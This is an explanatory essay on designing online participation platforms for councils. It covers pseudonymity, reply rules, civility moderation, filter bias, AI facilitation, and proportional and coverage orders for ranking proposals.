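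Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments from before and after these changes. They scored each for cognitive complexity, a measure from psychology that software can estimate by counting words. Long words, causal words such as "because" and tentative words such as "perhaps" raise the score, while negations and words of certainty such as "absolutely" lower it. Earlier research had found that high scores correlate with giving reasons for one's position, which is part of deliberation. The scores do not measure respect or willingness to listen.

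Comments scored highest on average in the period of lasting pseudonyms. After the first change, the average rose by about 0.6 points. Some of this could have come from trolls leaving, so Moore and colleagues looked separately at 47,657 people who had commented both before and after the change. These people's scores rose by 0.24 points. That effect is modest but not trivial, given that an earlier study of the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between speakers from governing and opposition parties.

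Moore and colleagues conclude that people changed how they wrote and that changes in who was writing mattered little. Their figures allow for a larger effect of who was writing, because 0.24 is less than half of 0.6. The distinction matters less to a council than to psychologists, since a council would welcome both better comments and fewer trolls. But the number of people commenting fell sharply over the whole period, so a council would want to know whether any sincere residents had left with the trolls.

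Scores fell again after the move to real names, including among the 8,805 people the researchers could follow across the change. The site changed its commenting venue at the same time, which weakens the evidence against real names. Moore and colleagues suggest that people commenting through Facebook may have been writing for their friends instead of other readers. The researchers also could not tell whether moderation had changed between the periods.

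Some evidence on abuse favours real names. *Real Name, Real Face, Real Talk?* (2025) reports that on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, users who show their name and face tend to post less toxic content. But these users chose to identify themselves, and anyone who plans to be abusive has a reason not to, so the result doesn't show how users would behave if a site forced them to use their real names.

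Using real names is also riskier than it once was. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* points out that anyone with a search engine can now use a full name to find a mass of permanent information. If a tenant complains about damp on the council's site under her real name, her next landlord may find the complaint. The people with most to fear from this are often those an inclusive process most needs to hear. In a limited parallel from secondary schools, girls were more likely to prefer anonymous discussion, and pupils who had discussed an issue anonymously voiced more opinions in a later discussion than those who had used their names.

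Lasting pseudonyms are the best option overall. They protect the tenant from her landlord, which serves inclusion, and they let other residents hold her to what she wrote last week, which serves dialogue. Their main drawback is that the operator still knows who everyone is. Mikhaylovskaya warns that most platforms depend on one central server, so a single breach could compromise the whole process, and whoever manages the server has considerable power over the process. Where residents are criticising the council on the council's own site, an independent body should hold the list that links pseudonyms to people.

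### Live or in writing

In a live discussion, such as a video call, everyone takes part at once, while in an asynchronous discussion people read and answer when it suits them. *Anonymity and Asynchronicity as Key Design Dimensions* examines which format better helps participants listen to everyone and understand what they say. On a video call, people drift off to other windows, which is harder to notice than distraction in a room. In a written discussion, someone who has lost the thread can reread a difficult point or look something up.

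The paper's argument for anonymity draws on what Fricker called testimonial injustice. If readers cannot tell a speaker's sex, race or age, their prejudices about those traits are less likely to affect how they judge what the speaker says. The paper concludes that in small and medium-sized groups, written, asynchronous discussion under lasting pseudonyms is likely to produce better listening than a video call under real names, and even than a well-run meeting in person.

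This conclusion is a forecast based on studies of one feature at a time and a small experiment that tentatively suggests timing matters more than anonymity. There are two reasons to be cautious about it. First, written language can reveal schooling or a foreign first language, so a pseudonym won't hide everything that triggers prejudice. Second, although people can go back and read what they missed, they can also scroll past a speech they disagree with, which they would have to sit through in a meeting.

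For most councils, access is reason enough to let people post at any time rather than meet live. Duinoord's residents posted at many different times of day. A live meeting would have excluded anyone working a shift at that hour. But conversation through posts is slower and less substantial. One woman in Duinoord said she missed having a meeting where she could explain her proposal and answer questions about it. A council could hold one or two live sessions during the six weeks and post a written record for everyone else.

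### How much one person may say

Giving everyone a fair chance of being heard achieves little if a few people write most of the comments. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) examines why this happens. In the experiment, 520 Americans were recruited into six private Reddit communities and asked to discuss twenty political issues over four weeks. Of these, 331 wrote a total of 5,819 comments, and the most active participant wrote 114.

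People who saw the discussion as toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, the people who saw it that way wrote more. Men also wrote more than women. A hostile atmosphere thus seems to silence some people while the most active keep writing as much as before or even more. Much of the study's evidence here is correlational, so part of the pattern may reflect how different people perceive the same discussion.

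In two of the communities, Oswald and colleagues offered participants two dollars for each day they wrote a serious comment. This made participation only somewhat more equal, even though the incentive was strong. They suggest that a platform might instead limit how many comments each person can post per hour, but they did not test this.

In Duinoord, the most active commenter wrote 28 comments and the next most active wrote 13. A limit of five per person would have removed 31 of these comments without adding any from the residents who wrote nothing. It would help inclusion only if quieter people spoke up once the page was less crowded, or if readers paid more attention to the remaining comments. It would also burden anyone with a good reason to write often, such as the author of the language-class proposal, who may have a dozen questions to answer. A sensible limit would exempt authors' answers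 under their own proposals.

In a live discussion, one person's long speech leaves less time for others. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, a video system that Fishkin and colleagues developed, therefore queues speakers and limits the length of each turn. The software also transcribes the discussion as it happens and checks it for offensive content. According to *Anonymity and Asynchronicity as Key Design Dimensions*, if it detects any, it asks the participants for feedback to decide whether to block the speaker.

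A queue with a time limit can cut off a speaker mid-explanation, which a human chair may feel awkward doing. As Mikhaylovskaya notes, men often end up with more speaking time than women in deliberative groups, and a clock that everyone can see makes this less likely. But a queue is worse for dialogue, because by the time a participant's turn comes, others may have moved on from the question she wanted to answer. Asking the group whether to block someone is also risky, because a majority may be quick to find a dissenter offensive.

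### Whether people may answer one another

Decidim Barcelona threads its discussions, so each reply appears beneath the comment it answers. Anyone who comments directly on a proposal can mark their comment as positive, negative or neutral. *Deliberative Platform Design* (Aragón, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2017) examines which of these comments start conversations, using the discussion of the city's strategic plan.

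The plan attracted 10,860 proposals and 18,192 comments. Of the 16,217 comments made directly on proposals, 5,198 were marked positive and only 798, about 5 per cent, were marked negative. The negative comments were more likely to receive replies, and they became more prominent as discussions grew larger. When one resident proposed a municipal ice rink, two supportive comments got no replies, but a third comment, which questioned spending public money on a winter sport in a Mediterranean city, started a discussion.

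Aragón and colleagues describe the shape of such a discussion with three numbers. Its width is the largest number of comments on any level of the thread, a rough sign of how many people joined in. Its depth is the number of levels, a rough sign of how long the exchange of arguments went on. The h-index, which combines the two, is the highest level h with at least h comments. The ice-rink discussion had nine comments on three levels, with at least three on the third level, so its h-index was 3. The h-index is low both for a long row of comments that nobody answers and for a long argument between two people.

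These numbers don't depend on language, which was useful in a bilingual city, but they don't measure what people wrote, so a quarrel and a careful exchange can have the same shape. The study therefore supports the conclusion that open disagreement gets people to answer each other, but not that threads produce deliberation. A site that discourages objections to keep things pleasant will probably lose conversation too.

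Duinoord's site encouraged objections by placing arguments for and against each proposal in separate columns. It received 73 arguments in favour and 59 against. On Belo Horizonte's site, which had no such columns, between 11 and 28 per cent of comments opposed the projects. Threads do not guarantee that participants will reply to one another. In Barcelona, 1,975 comments, or about 11 per cent of the total, were replies to other comments, and the share in Duinoord was also 11 per cent.

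Polis, a tool for collecting opinions from large groups, allows no replies. It shows each participant one short statement at a time, which the software selects partly at random, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains. Participants vote on the statement and can submit their own, and the software uses the votes to group people and score statements. Pol.is' *Motivation* explains that the designers wanted to keep a conversation with millions of people coherent, let newcomers join at any time without feeling intimidated by what came before, and help people feel safe.

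The Taiwanese government's e-petition site, Join, has made a similar choice. According to a transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office of that government, Join follows a model from Reykjavik in which people can post points for or against a petition and vote on them, but cannot reply to the other side.

These are good reasons, mainly concerned with inclusion. A thread with four hundred replies deters latecomers, and people silenced by hostility may well prefer a site where nobody can reply. The neighbourhood session shows most clearly how a no-reply rule limits dialogue. Under that rule, the neighbour could not have asked whether the library had a free room. She could have submitted a statement such as "The class should meet in the library", but the proposer could not have explained that she had already checked, and voters on that statement might never have seen the original proposal.

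Mikhaylovskaya accepts that Polis can move a crowd towards agreement. Participants can see where the groups disagree and respond indirectly by writing new statements that both sides might accept. But she argues that when people cannot reply, they engage only superficially with one another's arguments and lose the back-and-forth that makes deliberation valuable. She is right that they lose direct dialogue. A council can still use such a tool early on to find out what people think about a broad question, then open discussion threads once there are proposals to improve.

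A site could also allow only some kinds of reply. Duinoord's comment box began with the words "I am in favour of/against [the proposal] because…", which prompted people to give reasons but seems to have discouraged some of them from asking questions. People who posted a proposal also could not revise it once somebody had commented, so they could not add good suggestions to it. A button for asking questions and the ability to edit a proposal in response would have made possible much of what the neighbour and the author did for the language class.

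Reply rules work alongside other platform features. Katharina Esau, Dennis Friess and Christiane Eilders compared user comments in news forums, on news websites and on Facebook, and judged how far people gave reasons, answered each other, showed respect and made constructive contributions. They report in *Habermas by design*, a Policy & Internet interview, that the forums did best and Facebook worst, although Facebook attracted much general engagement. They associate better discussion with moderation, asynchronous exchange, clear topics and available information.

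The platforms differed in several of these ways at once, and probably in their users too, so the comparison is better evidence for the combination of features than for any one of them. The result is consistent with the fall in reason-giving when the Huffington Post moved its comments to Facebook. Esau, Friess and Eilders add that people write better comments when they want to contribute to something meaningful. A council can easily encourage this by stating at the start who will read the comments and what that person can decide.

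### Civility and who sets the tone

The case for civility rules rests on both dialogue and inclusion. Few people try to understand someone who is insulting them, and the Reddit experiment suggests that people who find a discussion toxic tend to stay silent. Moderators who remove abuse may therefore let more people speak than they silence.

The evidence that such rules work is patchy. Two of the Reddit communities received reminders to "stay civil, respectful, and on topic", and Oswald and colleagues found no effect on toxicity or participation. The comments averaged 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers think removing or penalising toxic comments might have worked better than reminders. On Mastodon, servers with more moderation have less toxicity, though calmer communities may also be more willing to accept moderators. Duinoord had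 no active moderation and saw no offensive messages; a small neighbourhood discussing bushes and pavements may need little moderation.

The main objection to requiring calm argument comes from the political scientist Lynn Sanders and from Iris Marion Young. Sanders argued in a 1997 essay that calls for deliberation favour people who already know how to sound moderate and reasonable. These people tend to be better educated and to have higher status, and listeners take their manner as a sign of better arguments. Others may have equally good reasons but seem not to be deliberating because they speak with anger or tell a story about their own lives. Sanders wanted to make room for testimony, in which people describe their experience in their own words. Young likewise defended storytelling and rhetoric as legitimate ways to address fellow citizens. A rule of calm argument can therefore cause what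 she called internal exclusion.

This objection applies more to rules about tone than to rules about abuse. Suppose a resident writes, "You've ignored us for ten years, and my mother fell on that pavement again on Sunday." The comment is angry, but it insults no other participant and gives the council a fact it needs. Another resident remarks politely that people from the estate are not the sort to look after benches. A rule requiring calm would exclude the first comment but allow the second, which does more to keep people out of the discussion. A better rule would ban threats, personal insults and contempt for groups of people, but allow anger and swearing at the council.

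Measures of quality can have the same slant. The score that Moore and colleagues used rises with long words and tentative phrasing and drops with negations and certainty, so the woman whose mother fell would lose points for sounding certain, even though she has every reason to.

Software can spread the problem by applying one idea of tone to every comment. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that when classifiers were trained on widely used collections of tweets, tweets by African Americans were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. The people who labelled the training examples had often marked African American dialect as offensive, and the classifiers reproduced this pattern. Many filters now use large language models, which work differently, so a council cannot use the 2019 figure to estimate a current filter's error rates, which could be higher or lower.

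It can measure them. In an invented example, a panel of residents reads past comments and agrees that 900 are acceptable, 700 by people who write in the standard language and 200 by people who write in a local dialect. The council then runs the filter on all 900.

| | Standard language | Local dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 14 | 16 | 30 |
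| Share wrongly flagged | 2% | 8% | 3.3% |

The filter flags acceptable comments in dialect four times as often as those in the standard language. A technical evaluation that reported only the overall error rate of 3.3 per cent, which sounds tolerable, would miss this difference. Anyone assessing the filter for inclusion therefore has to look at the two groups separately. The assessment also depends on who sits on the panel, because a panel with no dialect speakers might share the filter's mistakes and not notice them.

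The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. If the software deletes the comment, its author may leave without knowing why it was deleted. If the software passes the comment to a moderator who can publish it within an hour, the harm is much smaller, though dialect speakers would still wait more often than other people. Moderator review also requires staff time.

### AI facilitation and equality

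Mikhaylovskaya argues for AI facilitation partly because human judgement is biased. A facilitator guides a discussion, keeps it respectful and makes sure everyone can speak. She holds that equality in deliberation requires that participants' views receive impartial consideration, that nobody dominates or pressures the others, and that vulnerable groups get extra attention where they need it. Human facilitators can undermine impartial consideration. In Paolo Spada and James Vreeland's experiment with politics students, participants' stated opinions shifted when facilitators expressed their own views. Many real projects recruit facilitators from the local community, where they have an interest in the outcome, and some facilitators receive no training.

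Human moderators are also in short supply. *Reason against the machine?* cites Klein's estimate that an online discussion needs one moderator for every 20 users. At that rate, a site with 2,000 active residents would need 100 moderators, more than most councils could pay for.

Mikhaylovskaya would give software the routine tasks: keeping time, flagging insults and threats, and summarising what people have said so far. Human facilitators could then concentrate on the participants. For example, they might notice that someone has tried to speak twice and given up, and offer her more time. Mikhaylovskaya doesn't want software to replace facilitators, because it misses the context and human dynamics that matter most for marginalised participants, and because people tend to prefer moderation that involves a human.

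Mikhaylovskaya's case is convincing for timekeeping, where everyone can check the clock, but weaker for summaries. She argues that tools built by independent specialists have no personal stake in the debate, but grants that they can pick up the biases of their developers and training data. A summary tool that tends to leave out objections to the park benches would do so in every group that used it, whereas a facilitator who favours the benches influences only one group. Residents who read only the summaries would not know what they had missed. Facilitators could reduce this risk by asking the people whose views a summary describes to correct it before others rely on it.

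Mikhaylovskaya's further safeguards include involving marginalised groups in designing the tools and having ethics committees review them. These would help with bias, but they might not persuade people who distrust AI to take part. People are less willing to join a deliberation that uses AI than one led by humans, and they expect its quality to be lower, although those who view AI favourably are more open to it. A tool meant to help quieter residents could therefore keep others away. A council that draws participants by lot could test this by inviting half of them to sessions with AI facilitation and half to sessions without, then comparing who accepts.

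## Choosing the order in which proposals are shown

Even if a council admits everyone, protects their identities and lets them reply to each other, a resident's proposal may go unread because it is on the ninth page of a list. Long lists are normal. Across 19 consultations on four platforms, Janssens and Van De Putte found a median of 628 proposals and a mean of 2,724. A few very large consultations raise the mean, including a Europe-wide one on Decidim with 18,859 proposals. The smallest, in the German city of Trier, had 82, still more than most visitors would read.

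They also worked out from developers, manuals and demonstration sites how eight platforms order proposals during discussion.

| Platform | Default order | Can users change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adhocracy+ | Newest first | Yes |
| OpenStad | Newest first | Yes |
| Your Priorities | Newest first | Yes |
| Decidim | Random | Yes |
| Parta | Random | No |
| Consul | Most support in the last few days | Yes |
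| LiquidFeedback | Proportional | No |
| Go Vocal | Unknown | Yes |

The platforms' default sorting orders differ widely, although most of them serve the same purpose. Where users can choose the order, the usual options are newest first, most approvals first and random.

Consul has a different default for participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose publicly funded projects. Hausladen (2026), in *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting*, audited Consul sites in Europe and Latin America and found that all of them showed proposals in random order by default. Seven offered no other order. The paper describes Consul's lists as typically ordered by popularity, recency or comments, but this fits the optional orders better than the defaults.

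### What the list is for

The right order for showing proposals depends on what the list will be used for next. Janssens and Van De Putte distinguish between sorting for online discussion, for an offline meeting and for a vote.

During online discussion, the list changes as people post and approve proposals, and different visitors can see different versions. A meeting, however, needs one shared shortlist. In one neighbourhood of The Hague, likes on an OpenStad site determine which items go to the neighbourhood council. Janssens and Van De Putte think that both such an agenda and the options put to a vote should reflect the size of the groups behind the proposals. On the ballot itself, options near the top may gain votes merely because of their position, as candidates in many elections do. A council can counter this by shuffling the options separately for each voter.

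OpenStad shows the newest proposals first during discussion and shuffles them for the vote. Decidim shuffles proposals during discussion and sorts them by approvals once people have evaluated them. Decidim's approach is easier to defend during discussion, but if people then vote from the sorted list, the proposals that already lead also get the advantage of appearing first.

The stages also affect each other. In Munich's 2025 participatory budget, residents submitted 1,043 proposals, the city put the 459 admissible ones online, and the 20 with the most likes went to the final vote. The order in which residents saw the proposals during the liking stage therefore helped determine which ones they could later vote for.

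### How sorting by date, chance and popularity fails

Newest first gives every proposal a short turn at the top. If 628 proposals arrive evenly over six weeks, about 15 come in each day, and a proposal drops off a first page of twenty after roughly 32 hours. Authors can get more time by reposting a copy every other day, or by waiting until just before the call closes. Oldest first favors people who are ready when the call opens, because their proposals stay at the top throughout. Janssens and Van De Putte object that both orders reward timing, even though written discussion was meant to let people contribute when it suits them.

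In a random order, proposals gain no advantage from timing or popularity. Janssens and Van De Putte see three drawbacks. The proposals that a visitor happens to see may have hardly any support, residents lose an obvious way to bring a good proposal to other people's attention, and some proposals can still get more attention than others even though all had the same chance of being shown.

Shuffling can keep some proposals off the first page, and how many depends on the kind of shuffle. Parta draws a new order each time somebody opens the list. Decidim and Consul keep one order until the browser session ends, so that readers can find a proposal again. Go Vocal shows everybody the same order and changes it each day. With 628 proposals and twenty to a page, about a quarter of them would never reach Go Vocal's first page in six weeks. A separate shuffle for each visitor largely avoids this, provided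 there are many more visitors than proposals.

Sorting by approvals lets a large group push everyone else's proposals far down the list, although it looks more democratic and is familiar from social media. Behrens (2014), one of the developers of LiquidFeedback, describes the problem from experience in *The evolution of proportional representation in LiquidFeedback*. Germany's Pirate Party was an early user of this discussion and voting software. Suppose one proposal has 60 per cent support, and 41 per cent of participants support a hundred further proposals of their own. Those hundred take places 2 to 101, and a proposal with 38 per cent support comes 102nd.

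An administrator could delete some of the hundred proposals, but would first have to judge whether they were a malicious flood or the work of a productive group. LiquidFeedback's developers didn't want to give anyone that power. They tried limiting how often each person could post, which worked with a few thousand participants but does not work with far more. If everyone may post once a day, an organised 5 per cent of 100,000 participants can post 5,000 proposals a day.

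Skowron, Lackner and colleagues prove in *Proportional Rankings* (2016) that sorting proposals by number of approvals guarantees nothing to a group smaller than half of the participants, however far down the list its members read. If 60 per cent of participants all approve the same proposal, however, this order guarantees that they will on average approve at least one of the first three proposals.

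### Correcting approvals for exposure

Approvals also depend on how many people saw a proposal. Suppose two proposals are equally good, and one reader in ten would approve each. One gets a lucky early approval and moves to the first page, where 100 people a day read it. The other stays on page five, where 10 people a day read it. After ten days they have about 100 and 10 approvals. Anyone looking at the totals would think the gap reflected quality, and sorting by approvals would keep widening it.

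Both proposals have an approval rate of 10 per cent, which is the number of approvals divided by the number of readers. But this rate is unreliable when few people have read a proposal, since two approvals from three readers make 67 per cent. Janssens and Van De Putte therefore argue that a platform should move a proposal down for lack of approvals only after enough people have inspected it. If one reader in ten would approve a proposal, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of its first 20 readers will approve it. With 50 readers, the chance falls to about half a per cent.

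A floor of fifty readers per proposal takes up much of visitors' attention, though. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 visitors opened 11 proposals each. Giving 200 proposals fifty readers apiece would take 10,000 of those 11,000 openings, leaving only 1,000 for sorting by approvals. At the same rate, a consultation of median size, with 628 proposals, would need about 2,850 visits just to reach the floor. A council should estimate its traffic before it sets the number, and a small town may have to settle for twenty readers. Showing the least-read proposals first would reach the floor with fewer visits than a shuffle, which gives some proposals many more readers than they need.

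It is still unclear how to tell whether someone has inspected a proposal, since people can open a page without reading it. Authors could also inflate their approval rate by sending the link only to friends, so the calculation should exclude readers who did not come from the list, along with their approvals.

Hausladen tested FairFeed, a form of exposure correction, in a simulation based on Munich's 459 proposals and 7,134 participants. Each simulated resident arrives to support one proposal and then browses. FairFeed scores proposals by whether they match the topics a resident has declared an interest in. It adds a bonus to any proposal with less than half the average exposure and subtracts points for rejections by other residents. Hausladen compared FairFeed with three existing orders and counted the proposals that got at least 49 views, which is half of what each proposal would get if all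 views under FairFeed were divided equally.

| Order | Proposals with at least 49 views |
|---|---|
| Newest first | 7–8% |
| Most comments first | 7–8% |
| Random | 98% |
| FairFeed | 100% |

In the simulation, the median proposal got nine views under the newest-first and most-comments orders. A random order did almost as well as FairFeed by this measure, without asking residents anything about themselves. Simulated residents looked at about 5.2 proposals each under FairFeed, compared with at most 3.8 under the other orders. But Hausladen had assumed that people keep reading as long as proposals match their interests, so this advantage still needs to be tested with real residents, which Hausladen plans to do. The simulation did not include an approval order.

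Munich lets people sort proposals by comments, but its data from the 2026 round give a good reason not to. A single account wrote about 40 per cent of all comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

Order can also affect how people judge the proposals they read, which even a perfect count of readers would not correct. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) analyses how the first proposals people see can become the standard for judging the rest. Someone who sees her favourite first may approve nothing else, but she might have approved several proposals if she had seen it last. In the paper's example, changing the order changes the winner even though everyone's preferences stay the same. This result is theoretical, but it gives a council another reason to shuffle the order separately for each visitor when collecting approvals, which spreads the effect across all the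 proposals.

### Sorting the list as a whole

Suppose everyone has read every proposal, so exposure no longer matters. Janssens and Van De Putte imagine 100 users and 30 proposals. A group of 45 users approves ten proposals (x), another 35 approve ten different ones (y), and the remaining 20 approve the last ten (z). An approval order lists all of x, then all of y, then all of z. A visitor who stops after three proposals has seen only proposals from x, and 55 of the 100 users approve none of those three.

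The approval order goes wrong because it scores each proposal without regard to what is already on the list. A proportional order takes this into account. One way to build it, sequential harmonic weighting, goes back to the nineteenth-century Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and a proposal's score is the total weight of the people who approve it. The highest-scoring remaining proposal takes the next place. A person's weight falls to 1/2 once the list contains one proposal she approves, to 1/3 once it contains two, and so on.

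| Place | Score of the next x | Score of the next y | Score of the next z | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 | x |
| 2 | 22.5 | 35 | 20 | y |
| 3 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20 | x |
| 4 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | z |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | y |

If we continue the list to ten places, it has five x, three y and two z, about as close to 45, 35 and 20 per cent as whole numbers allow. The first z comes fourth under harmonic weights, but fifth in the proportional list that Janssens and Van De Putte sketch informally.

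A coverage order ranks each proposal by how many of its supporters don't yet have a proposal they support on the list. The first x proposal covers 45 people, the first y proposal covers another 35, and the first z proposal covers the last 20.

| Order | First five places | People with an approved proposal in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | x, x, x, x, x | 45 |
| Proportional (harmonic weights) | x, y, x, z, y | 80 |
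| Coverage | x, y, z, x, y | 100 |

The first three places cover everyone, so there is nobody left for the rule to count. Skowron and colleagues point out that the simplest version fills the remaining places arbitrarily. Janssens and Van De Putte's list in effect starts a new round, which brings up x, y and z again.

Designers can also choose an order between these. Skowron and colleagues study rules that multiply a person's weight by a fixed fraction each time the list gains a proposal she approves. A fraction of 1 gives the approval order, and a fraction close to 0 behaves like coverage. In the example, a fraction of one third gives x, y, z, x, y, z, which is the coverage order without restarting the count. A fraction of one half gives the same first five places as harmonic weights. *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality* (2022) develops another family of rules that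 can favour small groups to varying degrees. Its real-life example is the European Parliament, where small countries have more seats per inhabitant than large ones.

Fixed fractions also have better proven guarantees for small groups. Suppose a fifth of the participants all approve some proposal. Skowron and colleagues prove that, with a fraction of one half, members of this group will approve on average at least one of the first 20 proposals. With harmonic weights, they prove this only for the first 200. Both figures assume the worst possible pattern of approvals, and ordinary lists should do much better.

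They also ran the rules on 346 sets of real preferences, mostly from elections and surveys, and checked whether every like-minded group got its proportional share at every depth of the list. Harmonic weights fell short in 5 per cent of the sets, the approval order in 9.8 per cent and the simple coverage order in 42.6 per cent. The coverage order does not aim at proportional shares, so its result is no argument against it. The approval order's result suggests that large groups bury small ones less often than the example of x, y and z would lead us to expect. However, none of these sets had more than 25 options, and a group has far more room to flood a list of 628.

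### How LiquidFeedback does it

LiquidFeedback has used a proportional order since March 2013. Its method, Harmonic Weighting, resembles the sequential procedure but fills the list from the bottom. Behrens gives the steps:

1. Mark all proposals as unplaced.
2. Give each participant a total weight of 1 and divide it equally among the unplaced proposals she supports.
3. Add up the weight that each unplaced proposal receives.
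4. Put the proposal with the least weight in the lowest free place.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every proposal has a place.

For the groups of 45, 35 and 20, the result is again x, y, x, z, y. *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* (Papasotiropoulos, 2026) shows by example that the two procedures can differ when groups overlap. In a neighbourhood version of the example, three residents approve the benches and the language class, three approve the benches and new cycle racks, two approve only the class, and two approve only the racks. The benches have six approvals and the others five each, so the sequential procedure puts the benches first.

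LiquidFeedback's method puts the benches last. All six of their supporters split their weight between two proposals, so the benches get 3. The class and the racks each get 1.5 from people who also like the benches and 2 from people who want nothing else, for a total of 3.5. This is partly reasonable, because the class and the racks together give all ten residents something, while the benches and either of the others satisfy only eight. But the council would have to explain to the resident who proposed the benches why the most approved idea is at the bottom.

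According to Behrens, a group whose members all support exactly the same proposals is guaranteed to get one of them into the first N places if it makes up more than 1/(N + 1) of the participants. For the top three, that means more than a quarter. He also claimed a stronger guarantee for groups whose members agree on only some proposals. Haris Aziz, a researcher on voting rules, found a counterexample, and The Liquid Democracy Journal (2018), which had published the claim, withdrew it.

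Papasotiropoulos has since proved that, in the worst case, even a large group that agrees on many proposals can end up with no proposal near the top that any of its members approves. This can happen when members also like other proposals. While these individual favourites are still unplaced, the shared proposals receive little weight and are placed low. The favourites are then placed low too. Such cases are probably rare, since the method fell short in 5 per cent of the real preference sets that Skowron and colleagues tested, the same share as the sequential procedure. LiquidFeedback's users should still know that the guarantee is narrower than the word "proportional" suggests.

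Another reason not to copy the method for a general list is that LiquidFeedback applies it only to rival proposals on one issue, such as painting a bicycle shed red, painting it blue or building a new one. It uses a different procedure for suggestions that can all be adopted together. Behrens explains that under Harmonic Weighting, supporting a correction everybody wants, such as adding a missing comma, reduces a person's weight for everything else. People would learn to leave the correction to others, and if enough of them did so, it might never be made. A council's list consists mostly of suggestions that can be adopted together, since a neighbourhood can have both benches and a language class.

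### Why size should not matter during discussion

The argument for coverage starts from the fact that a political decision binds everyone. Bernard Manin concluded in 1987 that its legitimacy therefore depends on the deliberation of all, not just of those who end up on the winning side. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant argued in 1983 that a group is well represented in a discussion if its interests are presented faithfully, regardless of how often they come up or how likely they are to prevail. Readers who understand why twenty people need a language class gain little from a second proposal that gives the same reasons, and they would gain no more if two hundred people needed the class.

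Janssens and Van De Putte build on both arguments. In their example, if proposals are sorted by approval and people inspect only three, the groups of 35 and 20 cannot raise their concerns, and the group of 45 never learns what those concerns are. Coverage therefore supports reflection as well as inclusion. The textbook *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) similarly recommends giving as many voters as possible a representative when a committee's job is to deliberate rather than to take majority decisions.

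The 45 could object that both groups have ten ideas, so equal places on the list give each member of the 20 more than twice as much visibility. This would be a serious objection if places were a share of power. During discussion they give only a chance to persuade, and the larger group keeps its numbers for the vote. But this answer fails if the council uses the discussion list as a shortlist, as Munich did with its likes. Coverage during discussion is therefore fair to large groups only if a proportional or majority procedure follows.

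Coverage also treats approvals as a sign of different viewpoints, which can be misleading. Three streets may each approve their own proposal for benches, and a coverage order would then open with all three. Janssens and Van De Putte recommend spreading the list over neighbourhoods and topics first and only then looking at approvals. They would also check who wrote the popular proposals, because one author's repeated success may reflect writing skill or a wide circle of friends.

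Someone who cares mainly about good decisions might still want the most approved proposals on top, because many people judge better than a few. Janssens and Van De Putte reply that approvals measure quality only under three conditions: people are about equally competent, and better than chance, at recognising a good proposal; they judge independently of each other; and the proposals are equally easy to judge. If 120 members of a cycling club approve a cycle lane after reading the same newsletter, their approvals are closer to one judgement than to 120. An unusual proposal, such as closing a street to cars on Sundays, is harder to assess than a bench, so it may get fewer approvals even if it is better. Janssens and Van De Putte conclude that the argument from quality does not favour any of the three orders. That seems right for a broad question about a neighbourhood. For a narrow one, such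 as which of several similar bus shelters keeps out the rain, the conditions may hold well enough for approvals to indicate quality.

Experiments are needed to find out which display orders people see as legitimate, and nobody has yet run one. The closest evidence comes from a study of 180 students in Zurich, *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023). The students saw two ways of spending an imaginary city budget on 24 projects. One funded the projects with the most votes. The other used the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together.

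| | Most votes | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Fairness (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Fairness after an explanation (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.93 |
| Said they understood the method well | 87% | 49% |

The last row covers only the students who received an explanation of how the methods worked. Overall, 87 per cent of participants rated Equal Shares as the fairer method. Students tended to rate the most-votes outcome as fairer when more of their own choices were funded, but their ratings of Equal Shares did not depend on this. The result suggests that people can trust a method they only partly understand if they can see that it spreads the benefits.

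The students' judgments give modest support to proportional shortlists and weaker support to coverage. The students were judging who got money, whereas a place on a discussion list brings only a few minutes of other people's attention. They also came from two universities in one city. A coverage order has the advantage that a council can explain it in one sentence: the aim is to show everyone something they support before showing anyone a second thing they support.

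### Where a coverage order goes wrong

The rule that size should not matter gives odd results when one group agrees and everybody else acts alone. Suppose 45 people approve the same ten proposals, and each of the other 55 approves only her own. A coverage order starts with one of the ten. The group's second proposal covers nobody new, while each of the 55 individual proposals covers one more person, so all 55 come next and the group's second proposal is 57th. The first ten places then cover 54 people instead of 45, which is a small gain for hiding nine proposals that nearly half the participants support.

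Harmonic weights err in the other direction. Even the large group's tenth proposal scores 4.5, more than any proposal with a single supporter, so the group takes the first ten places. A fixed fraction of one third gives the group the first four places, and the 55 come next, which seems a better balance.

When nearly everyone likes a bland proposal, strict coverage can also penalize people for approving it. Suppose 90 of 100 residents approve repairing the library roof, and 60 of those 90 also want a night bus. The other ten want a skate park. Under strict coverage, the roof comes first and the skate park second, because everyone who wants the night bus already has the roof. Yet some of them may have approved the roof only as something they could live with. If 11 of the 60 had not approved it, the night bus would have come second. This discourages people from approving compromises in a discussion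 meant to find them. Counting each supporter who already has the roof as one third reduces the penalty. The night bus then scores 20 to the skate park's 10 and comes second without anyone hiding their support for the roof.

Janssens and Van De Putte allow for a minimum number of approvals, so coverage need not take absolute priority. The council might, for instance, require five approvals before a proposal can be given a place for coverage. It should apply this minimum only after the proposal has had its fifty readers, or no new proposal could qualify. Proposals that fall short can still appear in a few shuffled places on each page.

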